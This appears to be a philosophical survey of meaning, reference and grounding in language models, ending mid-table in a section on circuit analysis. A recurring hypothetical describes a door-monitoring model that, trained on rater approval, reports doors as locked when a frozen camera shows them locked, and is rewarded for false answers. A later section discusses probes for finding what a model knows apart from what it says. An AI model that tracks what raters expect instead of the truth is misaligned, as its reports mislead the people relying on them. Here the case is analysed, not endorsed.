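An externalist can accept this, because the same is true of people. Putnam invented Twin Earth to show that two speakers can be alike on the inside and refer to different things. The network trained here refers to H2O because the people who wrote its training text were writing about H2O. No behavioural evidence could separate the two interpretations of "water", but a record of where the training text came from would, so the word's meaning is not indeterminate.

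Lederman and Mahowald claim that models are sensitive to intelligibility. Hattiangadi and Schoubye wanted to show that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that usually accompany it. English* does not show this, because texts in English* are intelligible to the people who speak it, and so are the outputs of a network trained on them. A better test would use text that had the statistical patterns of a language but no meaning for anyone. Grindrod, making a different point, describes an artificial language whose expressions stand for nothing, and expects that a model could learn to continue it impressively. The output would be as meaningless as the training text, which is what Lederman and Mahowald's account predicts. They answer the complaint that the network responds only to statistics by pointing out that a photocopier responds only to ink, yet its copies have meaning.

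Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that any string is intelligible in some possible language, so being intelligible gives a model's output only the ersatz meaning that a reader supplies. On the inheritance view, however, the relevant language is the one that the writers of the training text actually used.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, resist the assumption that a model's output must inherit the conventions of English, since an AI system could use our words to express contents of its own. They suggest that the meaning of a model's sentences might depend on how Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, extracts and stores text. But they don't think just anything can give a system's outputs meaning. If someone says a pet rock is reporting snow because of where its quartz crystals lie, we can ask why crystals should have anything to do with meaning.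 We can explain why a chain of earlier uses matters to what a name means, because people use names to pass on information about distant things that they know imperfectly. People who ask a chatbot about Peano want the same kind of information, which is a good reason to extend the conventions of English to its answers.

Inheriting meanings from the training text cannot make a model's words more determinate than the words of the people who wrote it. If Quine was right, nothing settles whether our neighbour's "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, and nothing settles it for a model that inherits the word either. But inheritance does rule out interpretations on which people's "rabbit" refers to rabbits and the model's refers to something else.

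### Whether a model must intend to defer

Mallory objects that even if a causal chain connects a chatbot's words to its training text, the machine never intends to repeat those words. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that reference requires at most an implicit intention to use a word as one's community does. If it required an intention to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel. Nor can it require an explicit thought about one's speech community, since small children refer to things without one. Mandelkern and Linzen do not know whether language models have the implicit kind of intention.

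Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain what an implicit intention to defer might consist of. In their version of the Peano case, a student called Lucy forms a new concept when she reads about Peano, and that concept explains her later uses of his name. If she then named her aardvark "Peano", it would take a second concept to explain her use of the name for the aardvark. They deny that a model could have anything similar, partly because of their claim about vectors, but the experiments on "lamb" and "bank" undermine that claim.

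Researchers could try the aardvark case on a model by telling it that a user has an aardvark called Napoleon, then comparing its activations at "Napoleon" with its activations at the same name in a text about the emperor. If the activations differed, and swapping them changed the model's answer to "What does Napoleon eat?", the model would have something like Lucy's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still ask what those activations represented.

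Other philosophers don't require the intention. Koch replaces it with the design of the training process, which he thinks rules out aardvark cases. That is too strong, because a user can ask a chatbot to use a name in a new way, though the request then explains the new use. Grindrod cites Emma Borg's suggestion that speakers' intentions may explain how a convention began without being necessary each time someone follows it.

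### Shared names

Names shared by many people are harder for externalists. Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible* adapts Evans's idea that a name refers to the main cause of the information speakers associate with it. In their version, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, a system can refer to the object that was the "dominant causal source" of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. Perhaps none of them is the dominant source of what the network learned about the name, or perhaps a famous boxer is. If it is the boxer, a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer.

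The objection works against a principle that mentions only training. But the bank's chatbot has also received the customer's record, which is the source of the score. Wheeler describes a simpler case, in which he and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, and the Bank of America sends it automatic messages addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to the one whose form the bank's computer used, though nobody at the bank is thinking of either. Koch likewise accepts that a chatbot could pick up a name and its reference from a user's message.

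When a model learned a name in training, the rest of the text can often settle what the name refers to. Wheeler asked ChatGPT how it handles "Tom Jones". It replied that it would read a question about performing in Las Vegas as being about the singer, and one about central themes as being about the novel. The reply is weak evidence about the process inside the network, but anyone can check whether ChatGPT's answers follow that pattern. If a model then lists the singer's records, it is drawing on information that came from the singer.

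Sometimes nothing settles what a model's output means. If a model with no relevant prompt prints "Tom Jones was a kind man" and stops, its sentence may not be about any particular Tom Jones. "There is something in the boot" raises the same problem for a model trained on both British and Canadian text. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities, and that this could make its reference much less determinate than a person's. They add that people face the same problem on a smaller scale.

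### New names and new senses

The people who wrote the pretraining text used "locked" for locked doors, and so did the raters, who approved the 8 answers about the unlocked door because they thought it was locked. If the word kept that meaning, as the inheritance view holds, the answers were false, like Luke's text message. Dispositionalists had trouble allowing for a systematic error of this kind. Externalists can allow for it easily, because they hold that a word's meaning does not depend only on how one speaker is disposed to use it.

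Post-training can give a word a new meaning if developers intend it to. Koch notes that a system could in principle learn to deviate from human usage. Suppose a hospital trains a model to write "quiet" for any ward with more than two free beds. The trainers write down this definition and use it to label thousands of examples, and the staff who read the model's reports know the definition. "Ward 6 is quiet" is then true if Ward 6 has three free beds, even if a patient there shouts all night. Like the aardvark's owner, the trainers have given a word a new meaning, and the model's use of the word derives from theirs. "Quiet" keeps its ordinary meaning in English, and the same model may use it that way when it writes a story.

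If nobody told the staff, the meaning of the reports is less clear. The model's use of "quiet" would still come from the trainers' definition. But the staff, like Canadians who hear the British "boot", could not recognise the special sense. A nurse who took the report to be about noise could fairly complain that it was false.

A word can also change its meaning without anyone intending it. In the translation experiment, the networks came to use "punk" for children. On Kripke's account, "punk" should still have referred to punks, since nobody had decided otherwise. Evans had found the same fault in Kripke's account using the example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. Evans proposed looking at where speakers' current information comes from. The information the network passed on with "punk" came from captions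 about children, which supports the new meaning.

The word "locked" could change meaning in the same way for the model that watches the door, if the model received enough training on what raters see and nobody ever tried the handle. It is not clear how much training this would take, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model would slow the change. But the only reader of "punk" was a network that had learned the new use, whereas people who read "The door is locked" still use "locked" for locked doors and would object if they discovered the mistake. A change that began in one model could also spread to English. Grindrod thinks that even a consumer of a name can alter a naming practice if they have enough influence, as a prominent historian might by circulating a falsehood about Aristotle.

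Invented names are a problem for any account on which all of a model's meanings come from its training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who had played a critical role in the French Revolution, grown paranoid during the Terror, and been executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although nobody had called him that before.

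The words in the description could have inherited their meanings, and Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by means of a description. But the description also says that "Marion Starlight" wrote a famous pamphlet in defence of the third estate, which fits Robespierre badly. The best-known author of such a pamphlet was Emmanuel Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. The name therefore refers to Robespierre only if something other than a perfect fit with the description connects it to him. The user's intention might do this, but Lederman and Mahowald think the name would refer even if a random process had generated the prompt.

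They think the simplest explanation is that GPT-4 intended the name "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Theories of mind such as Dennett's attribute mental states according to what best explains behaviour, so on these theories such cases would be evidence that language models have intentions. The evidence would be stronger if the model answered further questions about "Marion Starlight" consistently, because a model that had not chosen a particular person could still produce a single plausible paragraph.

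### "I", "know" and "feel"

Models learn words such as "know" and "feel" from text in which people wrote about themselves and one another. If these words keep the meanings they have in that text, a chatbot's "I feel sad" means that whatever produced the sentence feels sad in the same sense that people do, not that the chatbot has learned to print sad text. A company that wanted "I feel" to have the weaker meaning would have to establish this new use among its customers, as the hospital did with "quiet" among its staff.

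We can know what the chatbot's sentence means without knowing whether it is true. People referred to water long before they knew it was made of hydrogen and oxygen, and they may now refer to sadness without knowing what sadness is. The chatbot's sentence is false if sadness is a state that only a living body can have, but it could be true if sadness is a pattern of processing that a computer could also carry out. We can't tell from the conventions of English which of these theories is right.

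The conventions may also be incomplete. People developed the use of "know" and "intend" when only people and other animals could plausibly be said to know or intend anything. They already extend such words to machines, and Mandelkern and Linzen observe that people will readily say a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup. If nothing in past usage settles whether "know" applies to a chatbot that reliably names the capital of Spain, then "I know that Madrid is the capital" may have no definite truth value when a chatbot prints it. Speakers could give it one by settling on whether "know" applies to such chatbots.

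When a language model outputs "I feel sad", the sentence is poor evidence of a feeling. In the training text, it appears where a sad person would write it, so a network that predicts text well may produce it in similar places whether or not it feels anything. When Wheeler asked ChatGPT why it was often right about how it works, it answered that it was reproducing publicly documented facts, not looking at its own hidden states. That answer may well have come from documents too, but it could still be true, just as a person can correctly describe their own liver after reading a textbook.

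A model can inherit from its training text what "know" and "feel" refer to, but not what "I" refers to, because "I" refers to a different person in each diary and letter. The "I" in a photocopied diary still refers to the diarist, and if a model's "I" worked the same way, it would refer to some stranger whose writing was in the training text. But the model can inherit the rule that "I" refers to whoever or whatever produces the sentence. The rule applies even if the speaker is mistaken about who they are. When Gemini apparently believed that it was Qwen and said so, it was wrong because its "I" still referred to Gemini.

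The rule does not specify what produces a chatbot's sentences. It could be the trained network, which may be taking part in thousands of conversations at once, or the run of the network that generates one conversation. It could also be the character the network is playing, or the whole product, including any notes it stores about its users. Suppose someone returns to a chatbot they used yesterday, and it prints "I have never talked to you before." This is false of the network but true of today's run. "My training finished last year" may be true of the network, but cannot be true of a run that began a minute ago. Human speakers rarely present such a choice, so the convention for "I" developed without a way to settle it.

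Grindrod leaves context-dependent words such as "that" for further work. Philosophers who explain such words without relying on a speaker's intentions usually appeal to gestures, tone of voice or what stands out in the surroundings, and a chatbot has little or no access to these. Developers could settle what "I" refers to by training a model to always use it for the same thing and telling users what that thing is. Without such a convention, users have to work out the referent from each sentence. If a chatbot prints "I'll remember that", the network's weights normally stay the same throughout the conversation, so the user needs to know whether the product will save a note.

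## What contact with the world contributes

The people who wrote the training text had seen rabbits and tried door handles, but a model trained only on that text has not. Some critics conclude that its words refer to nothing, however well they follow the conventions of English. On this view, the model lacks grounding, the relation to the world that gives words or internal states their reference.

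### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad compared a computer that manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up one unknown word leads only to more unknown words. Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have meanings that don't depend on the people who interpret the system.

Language models compute with vectors, which are less arbitrary than the marks in a dictionary because training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. But this similarity relates vectors only to other vectors, so *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that Harnad's question arises for language models too.

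Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. They imagine two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has never seen a coconut, so Bender and Koller expect it to fail when someone asks how to build a coconut catapult.

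Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like that. They therefore change the story so that the two people may never notice the octopus, which removes the behavioural evidence against it but leaves open whether its words refer. If the octopus came ashore and had to pick out a coconut, its skill with the word would not help. But Luke could not have picked out Peano either, and he still referred to him by deferring to other people. So the octopus's inability to pick out a coconut does not by itself show that its "coconut" fails to refer to coconuts.

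### A theorem about learning from text

Bender and Koller also considered a system that learns a programming language from raw code, without seeing what the programs do. Critics replied that code often contains assertions, lines that check that two expressions have the same value. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a system could learn from assertions alone.

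The learner can make any finite number of queries about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the answers are always correct. It must then give every expression a representation. It succeeds if a second program, which cannot make queries, can use the representations of any two expressions to determine whether they have the same value in each context where both can occur.

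Merrill and colleagues prove that this is possible if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and checks whether each has the same value as "2+6". It stops at the first match, perhaps "8", and uses that string's position in the order as the representation of "2+6". "4+4" leads to the same string, so it gets the same representation. The search always ends because "2+6" is itself one of the strings.

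Even this learner doesn't find out what the expressions refer to. It knows that "2+6" and "4+4" have the same value, but not which value. If every expression that stood for 8 stood for 9 instead, and vice versa, all the answers would stay the same. The positive theorem therefore doesn't rule out any permuted interpretation.

The negative theorem concerns expressions whose values change with context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages, each with its own secret number M, which may be infinite. Every program in a language contains a number n and defines an expression that is true if n is less than M. The learner has to represent this expression so that the second program can determine, for every n, whether the expression has the same value as "True".

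Suppose the learner asks about various values of n, the largest being 1,000, and finds that the expression is true each time. These answers fit both an infinite M and M = 1,001, which give different results when n is 1,001 or more. Because the learner gets the same answers in both cases, it will produce the same representation for both languages, and that representation must be wrong for one of them. Asking more questions only moves the point of disagreement to a larger n.

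This is the same difficulty as quus, a function that agrees with addition up to some point and then differs from it. Contact with the world would not remove the difficulty, because nobody can test infinitely many cases, either by reading or by looking. Someone who ran the programs and watched the screen would see "True" for each value of n they tried, which is what the learner was already told.

The theorem also requires the learner to be right about every value of n. If it only had to be right about values up to a million, it could find where the expression stops being true with about 20 questions, by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold. In their framework, the surrounding text alone determines what an expression refers to, but in English, which dog "the dog" refers to can depend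 on which dog is in the room.

### Meaning from relations between concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, though there is no such machine to refer to. Even for ordinary objects, they think, reference explains less than it seems to. A country could issue postage stamps that were made of clear glass, too small to see, or only online. Something is a postage stamp roughly because people pay for it and put it on a letter to have the letter delivered.

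Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mainly in its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to others such as payment, letters and delivery. A model can learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, just as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes them. The octopus knows less about coconuts than the islanders do, since it doesn't know what coconuts look like, but Piantadosi and Hill see no reason to call its concept of a coconut meaningless.

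This account plausibly explains how a model could know a lot about stamps. It explains less well how the model's states come to be about stamps, because the same relations can hold among different things. The problem arises even for Piantadosi and Hill's own example of a logical symbol, AND, which they say means logical conjunction only if it interacts in the right way with other symbols such as TRUE and FALSE.

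An AND gate is an electronic component with two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a high or a low voltage. The output is high only if both inputs are high. Engineers normally read "high" as true, but they could also read it as false:

| Inputs | Output | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | false and false = false | true or true = true |
| low, high | low | false and true = false | true or false = true |
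| high, low | low | true and false = false | false or true = true |
| high, high | high | true and true = true | false or false = false |

Every row is correct on both readings, so the same component computes "and" on one reading and "or" on the other. Swapping TRUE and FALSE turns the role of AND into the role of OR. A description of these roles therefore distinguishes AND from OR only if it already specifies which symbol is TRUE. Hattiangadi and Schoubye likewise deny that relations between concepts are enough to define meanings.

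Connecting the gate to something outside it helps narrow down the interpretations. Suppose there are two doors, and each input goes high when its own door is locked. An interpreter who took "high" to mean "unlocked" would have to say that both inputs were always wrong. If "high" means "locked", the inputs are right, and the output goes high when both doors are locked.

The mathematician Max Newman made a more general objection of this kind in 1928. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection of things can be given any structure, if there are the right number of them. Suppose a model's vectors for "cat" and "dog" are close together and its vector for "truck" is far from both. Paris, the moon and the number 7 have the same structure if we define "neighbours" to be true only of the pair Paris and the moon. So if we know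 only that the vectors share a structure with some things in the world, we have learned only that the world contains at least three things.

The "neighbours" relation is made up, whereas cats really are more like dogs than like trucks. If we prefer real similarities to invented ones, there are far fewer ways to match the vectors to the world, but the vectors don't supply that preference.

### Structures that match without labelled pairs

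If we consider only real relations, such as similarity of colour or distance on a map, it is an empirical question how far structure narrows the choice of interpretation. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an early experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022) on GPT-3, a model trained on text. The experiment used small grids of text characters, in which the position of one special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "northeast". After a few labelled grids, GPT-3 could apply direction words that the examples had not covered. It could do this even when the experimenters rotated the whole grid, but smaller models could not. In a similar test, the examples paired colour names such as "red" with their computer codes, and GPT-3 then gave suitable codes for other colour names.

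The compass shows how far structure can narrow the possible meanings of words. There are 40,320 ways to pair the eight words from "north" to "northwest" with eight directions. If neighbouring words must go with neighbouring directions, only 16 pairings remain, which are the eight rotations of the compass and their mirror images. Structure alone cannot reduce this number, because rotating or mirroring the compass leaves its internal relations unchanged. Showing the model which way north is leaves two pairings, and then showing it east leaves one. Text could in principle supply the structure, but someone has to provide those two examples.

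Less symmetrical structures may need no examples. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study in which Schnaus and colleagues matched a language model's word vectors to a vision model's image vectors without any labelled pairs, using only the relations among the words and the relations among the images. In a small test with ten kinds of image, they tried every possible pairing, and the best match was up to 100% correct. A method suited to larger problems sorted 51.1% of images correctly into ten categories, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Piantadosi and Hill cite earlier work that similarly translated between languages by aligning word vectors without a list of matching words.

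Ramidi and Scharp use the name Representational Alignment Hypothesis for the general idea that AI systems trained separately on text, images, sound or brain signals come to represent the world with the same geometry. Some researchers think this happens because the systems are converging on a fundamental level of reality. Ramidi and Scharp reject that conclusion because the shared geometry could also come from the training methods, the way human brains work or conditions on Earth. The geometries also don't always match closely. In a study of people listening to stories, relations among brain responses had an average correlation of only about 0.09 with relations among a language model's word vectors.

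Søgaard has proposed matching word vectors to image vectors as a way to make progress on the grounding problem. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) examines this proposal. But matching two systems to each other is different from matching either to the world. An English novel and its German translation match closely even if the country they describe is imaginary. An interpreter who wanted "cat" to refer to cherries could reinterpret the vision model's states in the same way, so that its state for cats also stood for cherries, and the vectors would match just as well as before. Harnad proposed grounding symbols in representations formed by the senses, but Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this leaves open what connects those representations to the world.

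A match is still good evidence that something in the world shaped both networks, because networks trained on such different data would be very unlikely to agree without a common cause. The photographs show cats because light from cats reached a camera, and people wrote about cats partly because they had seen some. If cats are the common cause, this causal history might fix what "cat" refers to, even though the agreement itself does not.

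### What a state was selected to track

A causal history contains too many causes to settle reference by itself. When a model prints "cat", the causes include cats, but also keyboards, web servers and the people who typed the training text. Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state's function determines which of these causes it represents, so that a state represents what it was selected to track.

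Selection here works as it does in biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept the ancestors of today's animals alive. Some cells in the visual part of the brain likewise have the function of detecting edges. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it has misrepresented the scene. Teleosemantics can therefore allow for systematic error, which is hard to do if dispositions settle meaning.

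Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model's internal state can refer to something if it meets two conditions. The state must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because it carried that information. They think text-only models easily meet the first condition. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any and learned about it from others, and a model likewise gets its information from what people have written.

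The condition about selection is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards only the prediction of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly argue that post-training adds a different standard. When raters prefer factually accurate answers, training preserves the internal states that help the model give them. Accuracy depends on the world, so those states acquire the function of tracking the world, even if the model still makes mistakes. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining can have this effect in narrow domains such as board games, where a network predicts moves better if it keeps track of the board.

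Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, think that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that models depend on people, but reply that this dependence explains how a model's states came to refer and does not make their reference less real. The uranium example supports them, since a person's dependence on physicists does not stop the word "uranium" from referring.

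Grindrod objects that post-training is a marginal adjustment, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a state's function doesn't depend on how impressive the system is. They also accept, much as Wheeler does, that if a network's weights matched those of a trained model by chance, its states would represent nothing. Even a little further training would start to give them content.

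### Whether training selected for "locked" or "looks locked"

Philosophers have long worried that selection may not determine a single content for an internal state. A standard example is a frog that snaps at both flies and small dark pellets. Its internal state could represent flies, food or small dark moving things, because all of these were present whenever its ancestors caught a meal. Coelho Mollo and Millière set such worries aside because they think of theories of content as scientific explanations, but an interpreter who must decide what "locked" means has to deal with them.

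The model that monitors the office door received both the camera's picture and the lock's electronic record. Suppose that early in training it had one internal state that tracked the picture and another that tracked the record. Only answers based on the picture would always have matched the raters' answers, so training would have strengthened the state that tracked the picture. If a state represents what it was selected to track, this one represents that the door looks locked to the rater.

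Someone could object to this by comparing the model to the frog, but the comparison fails in the 8 cases where the camera had frozen and the door was unlocked. The objection is that the frog's state persisted because of food, since pellets never fed a frog, and that the picture of the door was likewise useful only because it usually showed whether the door was locked. But a frog gains nothing from swallowing a pellet, whereas the model received full reward for its answer in each of those 8 cases.

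The company may have told its raters to reward true answers, but training adjusted the network according to their scores, not the instructions. The case for "locked" is stronger if we count the company's own choices as part of the selection. If the company tried several models and discarded those that left the office open to thieves, it kept the remaining one partly because that model tracked the lock. The state's content may therefore depend on which selection process we consider, and teleosemantics does not yet provide a way to choose between training and the company's decisions.

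In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's internal content might be partly or wholly "alien", because the model could track whatever matters for prediction or reward without dividing the world as people do. The content "looks locked to the rater" would be a mild example, since people can express it in English.

Even if the internal state represents how the door looks, the sentence "The door is locked" need not be about the door's appearance. Coelho Mollo and Millière derive the meaning of a model's outputs from the content of its internal states, so on their view readers could misinterpret the sentence by taking it at face value. On the view that a model's words inherit their meanings from the training text, the sentence still means that the door is locked. The inheritance view is more plausible here, because the people who read the answer use "locked"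 for locked doors. On that view, the internal state would represent the picture correctly, but the sentence it produced would be false.

### What images, tools and action rule out

Many current models train on images, use other programs and sometimes control robots. Images help to rule out interpretations that differ over how things look. If "red" meant green, the caption "a red door" would be false of a photograph of a red door. A photograph with a labelled compass would settle which way north is. But the picture of the door caused the problem in the office, and more pictures from the same frozen camera would not distinguish "locked" from "looks locked".

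Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that images are enough to ground a model. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, gets plenty of information from photographs. But they think its training doesn't give its internal states the function of representing the world accurately, so those states are unlikely to refer to anything in it.

Tools can supply information that the camera lacks. A model that looks up the lock's record gets current information about this door, which old training text could not contain. But access is not enough, since the model in the office already had the record and its answers still followed the picture. The company would have to reward answers that match the record when the record and the picture conflict. That would count against the interpretation "looks locked to the rater", but it would introduce another, "is recorded as locked", which differs from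 "locked" whenever the record is wrong.

Acting on the world helps fix what a model's outputs mean if training depends on whether the actions succeed. In the robotic system SayCan, a language model broke instructions into simple steps, which a separate controller carried out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the steps worked, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the robot's body added nothing to the model's grounding. By contrast, developers trained models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA to turn images and instructions into successful movements. Some internal states persisted in these models because they helped the models move objects.

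Suppose the company trained a robot to get through the office door as quickly as possible. If the robot relied on the frozen picture, it would waste time fetching a key for a door that was already unlocked, so training would favour a state that tracked something other than the picture. That state might still track "won't open when pushed", much like the rival interpretation that survived the inspector's test of the handle. If the robot sometimes met jammed doors, it could do better by distinguishing them from locked ones, since a key opens a locked door but not a jammed one.

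A picture of a door, a record of its lock, its resistance to a push and the way its key turns all depend on whether the door is locked. Each can mislead, but they rarely all mislead in the same way. If an internal state of the model responds to all of them, and training preserved that state because it worked across all of them, the bolt itself is the best candidate for what the state represents, because the bolt's position affects them all.

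A robot's actions can't settle whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, because a robot that picks up a rabbit also picks up its parts. Nor can they rule out an interpretation on which "the door" refers to the doormat, if it also changes what "push" and "open" stand for so that every report of the robot's success remains true. Ruling it out requires the further premise that a state refers to what it was selected to track, or to what caused it. On that premise, "the door" refers to the door, because the door's bolt affected the robot's score and the doormat did not. Putnam would reply that the premise is just more theory, whose terms can be reinterpreted in the same way.

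## What probes and circuit analysis can settle

Two models could give the same answer to every question about the office door but arrive at it differently. One might compute its answers from the camera's picture. The other might work out from the lock's record whether the door is locked, then print whatever the rater expects to see. We couldn't tell these models apart by comparing their answers, but we might by inspecting their networks.

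### Interpreting from behaviour or from all the facts

In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis both described an interpreter who starts with no idea what a person believes, wants or means. Davidson allowed this interpreter only facts about behaviour. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain, and has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts. Lewis did not regard this as a real-life task, because nobody knows that much about a person.

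Lewis's project is closer to a real task for a language model, since researchers can read every number in the network and rerun it with one number changed. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) adapts the project to AI systems. His interpreter starts from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and tries to work out the system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Listing the active concepts would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" would both be active in a system that represented "Don't kill humans". The interpreter also has to work out which propositions the system represents, and whether it believes each one, aims to make it true or merely supposes it.

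Probes and circuit analysis could count against some rival interpretations that no behaviour can exclude. For example, one version of quus differs from addition only for numbers too long for the model to read. Researchers might find that the network adds digit by digit and carries, with no step that checks the numbers' length. Kripke's sceptic would reply that this mechanism could just as easily be computing quus imperfectly as addition imperfectly. The finding therefore favours addition only if we prefer the simpler account of what the mechanism does.

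Chalmers finds two main principles in theories of what internal states represent. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, and the other is that its content depends on how the system uses it. An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues tested both. They trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from the network's activations. The probes identified which squares held black or white pieces, so the activations carried that information. When the researchers altered the activations so that a probe classified one square as white instead of black, the network chose moves that suited the altered board.

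Experiments on language models can give more mixed results. Other researchers edited a model so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. The edit had changed something narrower than a person's belief about where the tower is.

### A test that any yes-or-no feature passes

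Researchers normally train a probe on labelled examples, but a probe trained on raters' labels could also learn the raters' mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search.

They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?", write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for each version. From each activation the probe computes a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. Let p⁺ be this number for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. The loss for one question is

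loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Before training, the researchers subtract the average activation of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version's activation, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the probe might just detect whether the last word is "Yes" or "No".

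Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tested the effect of placing a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to have found information in the model about which answers were correct, regardless of the answers the model gave.

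The method rests on the assumption that few features of a network other than truth have this kind of consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth at all. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and take the probe for which p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

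[min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so this probe has the lowest possible loss whatever h is. For 10 questions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign the answers, and all of them reach that minimum. One assignment is correct, another gets every question wrong, and another might depend on whether the question has an even number of letters.

Farquhar and colleagues note that training may fail to find a perfect probe even when one exists. The probe in the original method can compute only a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. This restriction excludes very little when there are 10 questions and a thousand or more numbers in each activation. Subtracting the averages prevents the probe from giving all 10 questions the same answer, but it can come arbitrarily close to any of the other 1,022 assignments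 of yes-or-no answers unless the activations are specially arranged. With many more questions than numbers, the probe has much less freedom, and what it finds depends on which differences are most prominent in the activations.

To test this in practice, the researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes then did no better than chance on the reviews, and many identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the researchers included in the prompt whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion. The researchers point out that the probes might instead have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

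Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, partly repaired the method by sorting the questions into groups with similar activations and subtracting the averages within each group. This removes much of the effect of distracting words in the prompts, and it raised average accuracy on prompts containing them from about 0.5 to 0.77. They acknowledge that their version does not separate what a model knows from knowledge it is simulating.

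Telling a state that tracks the truth from one that tracks someone's beliefs is the harder problem, because simulated beliefs are consistent too. A network that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and it might represent the beliefs of the rater in the office as well. A rater who accepts "The door is locked" rejects "The door is not locked", so a state that tracks the rater's opinion meets the consistency requirement just as well as one that tracks whether the door is locked.

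The loss also does not determine which of the probe's two answers means "yes". Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two accuracies, but suggested using conjunctions to tell which answer is which. A statement "A and B" is never more probable than A alone. If a probe's numbers tend to be higher for such statements than for their parts, its high numbers probably mean "false". To use this test, an interpreter must already know which sentences are conjunctions, because swapping true and false turns "and" into "or", as it does with the AND gate.

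### Many circuits for one small task

In circuit analysis, researchers try to find the part of a network that performs a task, called a circuit, and work out what each component computes. They aim to show more than a correlation between a state and a property. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual methods lead to a single explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

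Their main example is XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", then checks that the first is 1 and the second is 0. Another computes "A without B" and "B without A", then checks whether either is 1.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
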